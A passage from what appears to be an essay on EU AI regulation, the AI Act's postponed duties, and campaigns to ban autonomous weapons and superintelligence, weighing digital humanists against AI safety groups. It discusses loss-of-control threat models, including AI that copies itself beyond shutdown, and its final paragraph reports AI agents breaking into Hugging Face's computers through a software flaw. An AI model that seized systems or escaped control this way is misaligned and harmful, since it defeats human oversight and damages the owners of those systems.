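| Forbidden practices | Bans in force since February 2025 | Same bans, plus sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and AI-generated child abuse material, from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Same dates |
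| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as recruitment software | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development but need not guarantee any level |
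| Systems in high-risk areas that the provider considers harmless | Provider must register them in an EU database | Provider must still register them, with less information |

The delay for high-risk systems may last past the official deadline. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The rule gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major changes, though those that update their software often will benefit less.

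The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can waive particular AI Act duties where product law already protects people equally well.

Some of the changes strengthen supervision or protect rights. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. More companies are also allowed to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Digital humanists have reasons both to support and to oppose this last change, because an employer can hardly detect ethnic discrimination without data on ethnicity, but such data is among the most private.

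### Personal data and AI training

The data-protection part of the package is not yet law. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not itself identify the individual. According to a 2026 document of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, the Commission's reasoning relies on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission also wanted to make it easier to train AI on personal data and reduce the number of cookie banners.

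The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. Ireland's minister Helen McEntee promised "high standards for data privacy" in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) described the position as more AI training and less data protection. Both have a point, since the governments rejected the most far-reaching change but still want to open personal data to AI training. Opening this data should trouble anyone who shares Prem's view that people cannot sign away their privacy, because a company could then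 use their data without even asking for consent.

### The case for simplification

The best argument for the delay was practical. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust, but the technical standards that would turn these words into tests were late, and so were many of the national authorities. A small company would have had to guess how accurate its product needed to be, with nobody to ask, while a large one could have paid lawyers for advice. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby group, made this argument in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), and it is a good one, because a rule protects few people if nobody knows how to apply it.

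Industry also argued that the Act would slow innovation. EPRS (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, cites scholars who share this concern, some of whom want the law to define "transparency" before requiring it. The Initiative called the claim that regulation hinders innovation demonstrably false, and George Metakides, one of its leading members, defended that view at a summer school in Vienna in July 2026. *Digital Humanism an introduction* (Metakides, 2026) lists seven decades of car safety rules, from brake lights to seat belts, and notes that manufacturers lobbied against all of them. The example shows that industry's complaints are a poor guide to whether a rule is worth having, but not that every rule is justified. Manufacturers also knew what a seat belt was, whereas some of the scholars cited in EPRS (2026) think "transparency" still needs a definition.

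Missing standards justify postponing companies' duties but not weakening them, since a company can train its staff, for example, without a European standard. Some of the governments that voted for the delay had helped cause it by failing to appoint authorities on time, and they could use the same excuse again in 2027. Parliament and the Council guarded against this by setting fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the dates to depend partly on when the standards were ready.

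### Who opposed the omnibus

Digital-rights groups led the resistance. On 9 July 2025, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the AI Act (Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). Before the package appeared, 127 organisations warned that it would covertly dismantle protections (Amnesty International, *Joint statement*). In April 2026 a coalition asked legislators to reject the AI part altogether (Amnesty International, *Open Letter*). A separate appeal concerned AI in products (HOPE, *Joint Open Letter AI Omnibus Annex I*, 2026). After the deal in May, several of the groups again called for rejection.

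The Digital Humanism Initiative mostly organised talks. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission's proposal, Rotenberg lectured on red lines and on whether the omnibus was "Simplification, or a roll-back of core digital rights". In January 2026 the Initiative announced Polis Digitalis, a series on how to ensure a democratic digital space. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, spoke in the series on 10 February, the month before Parliament adopted its position on the omnibus. At another event, described in the EESC's *Don't let Big Tech rewrite EU law*, he said digital rules should prevent "the interests and profits of a few from prevailing over the public interest". The Initiative's list of its activities up to March 2026 includes no public statement on the omnibus, which is surprising given the earlier petition on the same law.

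AI safety organisations were even less visible in this dispute. The known organisers of the joint letters are digital-rights, consumer and health groups, and it is unclear whether any AI safety organisation signed. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported Parliament's position, which passed by 569 votes to 45, but the institute is not known to have made a statement for or against the omnibus. In April 2026, while others were writing letters about high-risk systems, it commented on how the Commission should evaluate general-purpose models and enforce the rules for them (Uuk 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

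This was a sensible choice for a group worried about the most capable models, because the omnibus barely changed the duties that apply to them. Its only change there was to remove the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through an implementing act. The companies that demanded a two-year pause had wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well, so the safety side kept duties it could have lost.

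Even so, safety groups had reasons to object to the delay. High-risk systems include software that helps run electricity and water supplies, and the postponed duties include human oversight and robustness. Legislators themselves list "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks these duties address. The rules for AI used in a power grid will matter as much as the rules for the model itself if a capable AI agent one day controls part of that grid.

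### What the campaigns achieved

The critics' clearest success concerned the duty to register AI systems that providers consider harmless. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty, and companies could then have exempted themselves from the high-risk rules without telling the public. Digital-rights groups objected, Parliament and the Council both restored the duty, and the groups welcomed this in their April letter. Their objections may have influenced the outcome, but so may the opinion that the EU's data protection authorities gave in January.

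The ban on sexual deepfakes has a more obvious cause. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that it followed the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Greens and the Left welcomed the ban, though they said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. The ban was added within months of the scandal, whereas a year of petitions and letters failed to prevent a deadline from being postponed.

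The adopted text shows no influence from the Initiative's petition. The committee for the internal market, which had received the petition in 2025, approved the postponement on 2 June 2026. The parties had agreed unanimously in July 2025 to keep the petition open, but this did not commit them to vote for what it requested. Metakides presents the petition as a model of civic engagement, and a week after the Council had given final approval to the delay, he told his students that the prospects for the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act were "good". His optimism is easier to defend for the DSA and the DMA, which the omnibus did not target, but the Commission was already enforcing them before the petition.

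There is also no evidence that AI safety groups protected the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and companies had signed the code. Because the code already explained what to do, there was less reason to wait for standards.

The term "human-centric" in an EU text is not evidence that digital humanists shaped the rules. The Commission used it five times in its reply to the petitioners, which promised to enforce the AI Act, and Parliament and the Council used it in the first recital of the regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The Expert Group was already writing about human-centric AI in 2018, before the Vienna Manifesto existed.

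The petition could still give the Initiative a way back into Parliament while the data-protection negotiations continue. But the letter it is based on names only the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, not the GDPR.

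## Calls to ban autonomous weapons and superintelligence

The digital humanists' petition asked the EU to apply its existing laws. Two international campaigns go further and ask governments for bans, one on weapons that kill without a human decision and the other on superintelligence. The Vienna Manifesto clearly supports a ban on such weapons, because it leaves decisions that affect human rights to people. Whether it also supports a ban on superintelligence depends on what one expects AI to become.

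### Autonomous weapons in Vienna and at the UN

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has demanded a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. The Future of Life Institute took up the cause in 2015 with an open letter from AI researchers. One of the best-known campaigners is Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who now sits on the steering board of the Digital Humanism Initiative.

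On 29 and 30 April 2024, Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads", with about 1,000 participants from more than 140 countries. Alexander Schallenberg, the foreign minister, spoke of his generation's "Oppenheimer moment" and wanted people to keep making the decisions about who lives and who dies. In a keynote speech, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a former member of the EU's Expert Group, warned against trusting the accuracy of AI. He gave the examples of a camera that mistook a referee's bald head for a football and self-driving cars that had killed pedestrians. A digital humanist could have chosen the same examples. In its non-binding summary of the conference, Austria called for urgent work on an international legal instrument.

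Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where a single country can block any decision. Austria therefore also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks in New York, with three against and 15 abstentions. A year later, a similarly large majority backed another resolution on the subject, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

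UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but as of late 2026 there is none. The Geneva expert group's mandate ran until a review conference that November, which could not open treaty negotiations if Russia or the United States objected. Hannes Werthner, who initiated the Vienna Manifesto, praised the campaigners' foresight in March 2026 but said the campaign had not really helped much.

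Austrian diplomats already knew the term "digital humanism". Prem notes that the 2021 declaration by the Austrian, Czech and Slovak foreign ministers was called the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism, and Schallenberg was Austria's foreign minister then too. But there is no evidence that Austria justified its weapons campaign with digital humanism. Austria had hosted conferences on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons long before the manifesto existed, and that tradition is enough to explain the 2024 conference. The campaign may instead have influenced digital humanism, since the Digital Humanism Initiative held a lecture on how states could regulate autonomous weapons two months after the conference.

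### Tamburrini on weapons, nuclear war and the climate

Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples, one of the manifesto's 32 authors, argued against autonomous weapons in *Digital Humanism and Global Issues in AI Ethics*, a chapter in the same book as Stuart Russell's. His first argument concerns responsibility. Researchers had shown that small changes to a picture could make an image-recognition system mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Destroying a school bus, which the laws of war protect, would be a war crime if a person did it. If an autonomous weapon did it because of such an error, it would be unclear whom to hold responsible.

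Tamburrini takes his second argument from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Somebody who decides to kill an enemy soldier can still recognise that the soldier is a person. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die, which violates the victim's dignity. The same is true of landmines, but the comparison hardly helps defenders of autonomous weapons, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

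His third argument is that autonomous weapons threaten peace. Governments may go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, and weapons on opposing sides may react to each other unpredictably and too fast for anyone to intervene. Better image recognition would weaken the school bus argument but not the argument from dignity, and it might increase the threat to peace.

In the movement's textbook, Tamburrini later extended this work to what he calls large-scale threats to humanity, mainly nuclear war and climate change. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Autonomous ships that can follow submarines for months could weaken deterrence, because submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Deepfakes that make a leader look irrational could also weaken it.

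Tamburrini is especially critical of a 2021 proposal by an American government commission to use AI in early warning of nuclear attacks. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Tamburrini doubts that an AI system would understand the situation this way, though this objection has become less convincing in some respects since 2023. His other objections remain more convincing. Engineers have almost no data on real nuclear attacks for training such a system, and officers may trust its warnings too much. If they check each warning carefully, they may use up the time the system was supposed to save.

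Simple arithmetic supports him. A system that assesses sensor data once a minute makes about 525,600 assessments a year. If it wrongly reported an attack once in a million assessments, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. Since real attacks are extremely rare, almost every alarm would be false. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other participants at a Vatican meeting addressed the same combination of dangers in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

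Tamburrini thinks AI can help or harm the climate, depending on how people use it. It can find ways to save energy in factories and transport, but oil companies also use it to find new wells and extract oil more cheaply. The models also consume a lot of electricity. He asks researchers to reward efficient models as well as accurate ones, which they can do without waiting for power stations to become cleaner.

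Tamburrini refers to Nick Bostrom on human extinction and lists the Future of Life Institute among the bodies that study large-scale threats, so at least one manifesto author takes existential risk seriously. In the cases he discusses, however, the danger comes from people, and AI makes their weapons or industries more dangerous. He does not discuss machines that people can no longer control.

His ethical argument could still cover such a machine. He follows the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only human beings can bear moral responsibility, so morality would disappear from the Earth if humanity died out. Jonas concluded that people must act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", however far in the future the harm might come. This duty does not require counting future people or multiplying their number by a probability. If superintelligence threatened human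 survival, a digital humanist who accepts Jonas's argument would have a reason to oppose it that does not depend on longtermism.

### Two appeals in the autumn of 2025

Campaigns against dangerous AI in general produced two appeals within about a month. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October.

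| | Red-lines call | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | An "international agreement on red lines for AI", with "robust enforcement mechanisms" | A "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" |
| Time limit | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Ban lasts until both conditions hold |
| Conditions for lifting it | None, since red lines are meant to hold under any circumstances | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in" |
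| What it covers | Left to scientists and diplomats | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Support | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Almost 65,000 signatures soon after its release, and 71,390 by a later count |

The red-lines campaigners deliberately endorse no particular list, but they give examples of two kinds. Some would ban uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, deploying lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, social scoring, or making a chatbot pose as a person. Two of these match red lines that the Expert Group's members had proposed and dropped in 2019. Others would ban building AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human permission, or that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

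In the six months after the launch, the campaigners held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. All four risks that the EU's code of practice makes companies assess are on this list, which adds autonomous weapons and harm to children. Discrimination is again absent. Rival governments will probably always find it easier to agree on disasters they all fear than on rights that some of them violate.

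The campaigners argue that such agreements are possible because countries banned biological weapons during the Cold War, and inspectors have since overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons. These precedents are encouraging, but chemical weapons were easier to define than what the campaigners want to ban. Their deadline is less than four weeks away, and an enforceable agreement by then looks unachievable.

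None of the 32 people who wrote the Vienna Manifesto appears among the individual signatories shown on the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The list does include people close to the movement, such as Joseph Sifakis, Marc Rotenberg, Daron Acemoglu and Stuart Russell. It also includes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and Enrico Letta, whose report the digital humanists' open letter had supported. The signatory organisations include ALLAI, which Virginia Dignum co-founded, and a centre called Digihumanism, which is separate from the Initiative in Vienna.

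Among the signatories of the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute highlighted Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, but again no manifesto author. These names are a small selection from a very long list, so a manifesto author could easily be among the others. The two sets of signatories cannot be fully compared, because the manifesto's *Supporters* page counts 1,269 people but names only the ten who signed most recently.

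### Why only one of the bans needs a forecast

The manifesto's rule on human decisions concerns the role people give a machine, whatever its abilities. A simple drone that chooses its own victims breaks the rule as clearly as a highly intelligent one would. Killing someone clearly affects a human right, so applying the rule here requires no predictions. Even a weapon that never made a mistake would break the rule, because it would replace a human decision.

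A superintelligent system that only gave advice and left the decisions to people would satisfy the wording of the manifesto's rule. Digital humanism supports a ban only if one also assumes that companies may be able to build such a system and that it would not stay in its supporting role. Both assumptions are forecasts about AI, and a person can accept every principle in the manifesto while rejecting either of them.

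The ban's supporters have a partial answer. If superintelligence never becomes feasible, a ban would do little harm because it would forbid nothing that anyone could have built. But enforcing it would still be a burden, because inspectors would have to watch data centres and training runs and decide which projects were leading towards superintelligence. At a lecture in Vienna in 2026, a member of the audience pointed out that no gauge on a computer shows its owners when they are approaching superhuman intelligence. An inspector who guessed wrongly might stop a useful medical system or miss a dangerous project.

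The statement's second condition, public support, does not depend on a forecast of disaster. A digital humanist could hold that a few companies have no right to change everyone's working life and political power without asking the public, even if they could do so safely. This condition makes the statement more democratic than the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, which did not mention a role for the public. But the condition is vague, because the statement does not specify whether strong support means a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, or whether the public of one country could decide for the rest.

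### AlgorithmWatch's case against the focus on superintelligence

The watchdog AlgorithmWatch, which had published the account of the lost red lines in 2019, set out the main philosophical objections a few weeks before the superintelligence statement appeared. It is not part of the Vienna network, but it also starts from rights, democracy and the power of companies. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI has long-term risks but object to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about them.

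One objection concerns technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a path people cannot change. If superintelligence is inevitable, governments can only ask how to align it with human values, not whether anyone should build it. Loi and colleagues want superintelligence to be treated as one possible result of policy, which societies can promote or avoid.

This is a good objection to a company that says it must build superintelligence because somebody else will, but not to a campaign for a ban, since nobody would campaign to prohibit something they thought inevitable. If societies can choose to avoid superintelligence, a prohibition is one obvious way to do so. Loi and his co-authors never discuss this option, although the Future of Life Institute had already asked for a pause in 2023.

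They also object to false precision. Suppose there could be a million billion people in the future and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would save an expected billion lives, a thousand times as many as a hospital programme that is certain to save a million. Numbers this large outweigh almost any concern of people now alive, yet they depend on a probability that is a guess, since there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to estimate it.

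The objection is convincing against this kind of arithmetic, but, as Häggström observed, nobody needs to appeal to distant generations if AI might kill people now alive. The probability of that is also a guess, but so is the probability of nuclear war, and nobody concludes that governments should ignore the risk. Tamburrini argues for keeping AI out of nuclear early warning without giving any probability.

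Their third objection is that concern about extinction only looks politically neutral. Nearly everybody agrees that extinction would be bad, so a politician can support work against it without taking sides on wages, privacy or the location of data centres. Rights then get less attention because they are hard to quantify. Loi and his co-authors add that a government that violates rights may weaken its democracy, which may then be unable to cooperate with others against a later catastrophe. They think longtermists neglect such indirect risks because these are hard to model. They admit that the argument needs empirical research, but it matters to anyone who wants a ban, since only functioning governments could enforce one.

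The paper's weakest argument is that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it does not threaten their business. The paper also mentions $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety research. Some safety research does suit the companies, but a ban on superintelligence would not, because several of them have said they aim to build it. This version of the distraction argument therefore does not apply to the statement that followed a few weeks later.

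AlgorithmWatch proposes instead to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, test what chatbots tell voters, and investigate the working conditions of people who train AI. This work is useful and would help institutions prepare for worse dangers, but it would not reveal whether a company was about to lose control of a very capable model. Finding that out requires technical tests inside the laboratory.

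### The safety side's reply

Russell answered the charge of extremism by saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, and presenting it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The comparison with other industries is fair, since a company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Still, Russell makes the proposal sound milder than it is. Experts' estimates of the danger range from almost zero to almost certain, so the broad scientific consensus needed to lift the prohibition could take decades, and until then it would in practice be a ban.

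The Future of Life Institute has also moved towards the digital humanists' subjects. In its press release for the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute says that AI tools could bring about a "pro-human" renaissance and complains that companies are proceeding without broad public consent. It then published a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which its own copy dates to a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. By a later count, more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration.

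The declaration repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence, but a digital humanist could have written most of the text. Its signatories reject AI monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation, two complaints that also appear in the Vienna Manifesto. They want people to have rights over their personal data, companies to be liable for harm, and major changes to work and society to have democratic support. They also reject legal personhood for AI, as Julian Nida-Rümelin does. In a supplementary statement, the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO added that nobody should concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

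The declaration and the manifesto still differ on delegation. The declaration says humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", while the manifesto rules out delegating some decisions, even if people want to. The declaration would therefore let a city hand its welfare decisions to a machine that the city could overrule and switch off, which the manifesto would forbid.

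The organisers also publish a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe and 72% wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harm. The two demands were almost equally popular, so campaigners do not seem to need to choose between them to win over voters. However, a poll commissioned for a campaign is weak evidence of how people would vote once a ban had drawbacks.

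### What digital humanists said in 2025 and 2026

The Vienna movement's position on superintelligence has to be pieced together from conferences and lectures. After their May 2025 conference, the organisers wrote in *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025), "We firmly reject technological determinism", and said that humanity has both the capacity and the responsibility to shape digital change. This would allow a ban on superintelligence, because a society that can shape technology can also refuse some of it. In their published summary, the organisers instead call for technology and institutions to develop together, and describe their approach as "forward-looking" and "design-oriented", which suits people who want to improve technology more than those who want to stop it.

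Virginia Dignum drew a similar conclusion in her Vienna lecture "Beyond Hype and Fear" on 8 September 2025. She argued that hype and fear dominate the public debate, that AI is the result of human choices rather than an autonomous force, and that responsibility is the foundation of innovation rather than an obstacle to it. Her argument resembles Rumman Chowdhury's remark that AI is code that people write, and it has the same weakness, since people may be unable to control what they chose to build.

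Toby Walsh discussed superintelligence more directly. TU Wien's *The AI Race* (2026) announced his 26 March lecture under the subtitle "Boom or Doom?". However, he spent most of the lecture on present harms: chatbots and suicide, books companies had used for training without permission, and fraudulent advertisements on Facebook. Superintelligence came up only afterwards, when a listener asked for a reason to sleep well, having just finished *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction.

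Walsh did not rule out superintelligence, because he thought it would be conceited to regard human intelligence as the upper limit. He stayed calm because he believed that intelligent people overestimate what intelligence can achieve. Universities, he said, are full of clever people who change very little, because power lies elsewhere. He argued that planning laws and protesters would stop anyone from turning the world into a paperclip factory. He added that companies and governments already know more than any individual and have not destroyed humanity. He considered climate change the greatest existential crisis, and said that people have known what to do about it for 20 years but have not done it.

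This argument identifies a real gap in the simplest version of the case for existential risk, since a clever machine without power could do little. But Walsh is more worried about machines that are too stupid for the decisions people give them, such as choosing military targets in Iran or deciding on welfare payments in the United States. That worry partly answers the argument, because people who give so much power to unreliable systems are unlikely to withhold it from better ones.

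His comparison with companies is also incomplete. A company consists of people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go home, and a court can reach its managers and its money. A system made entirely of software has none of these weaknesses. Planning laws rely on people's fear of a fine or a prison sentence, so they would not restrain a program that had already copied itself to computers in other countries.

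Walsh's views show that someone can consistently support one ban and see little need for the other. He wants to forbid autonomous weapons because he thinks machines are unfit to decide who dies, and he is relaxed about superintelligence because he trusts institutions to contain it. He also praised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, so he believes democracies can prohibit a technology once they are convinced it does harm.

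Three months later, the Digital Humanism Conference of 24 to 26 June 2026 met under the motto "Orientation in turbulent times". In the programme text, Association of Digital Humanism's *Digital Humanism Conference 2026* (2026), the organisers listed "escalating narratives of existential technological risk" beside economic hype as forces shaping the present. They treated the risk as a narrative and did not say whether it was real. The sessions announced in OCG's *Digital Humanism Conference 2026* (2026) covered platform power, digital labour, young people and social media, and similar subjects. Those on AI governance and cybersecurity may have touched on loss of control. According to FWF's *Digital Humanism Conference 2026* (2026), a notice from the Austrian Science Fund, the conference was explicitly optimistic.

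All of this came before the warnings and resignations at AI companies in the autumn of 2026, so it cannot show whether those events changed anyone's mind in Vienna. The resignations weaken the claim that warnings about extinction mainly serve the industry, because a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to issue one is hard to accuse of promoting the company's product. They do not affect Walsh's argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is more of a problem for him, because the agents took control of that company's computers by finding a flaw in software. Nobody had to give them that power, and no law or protester stopped them.
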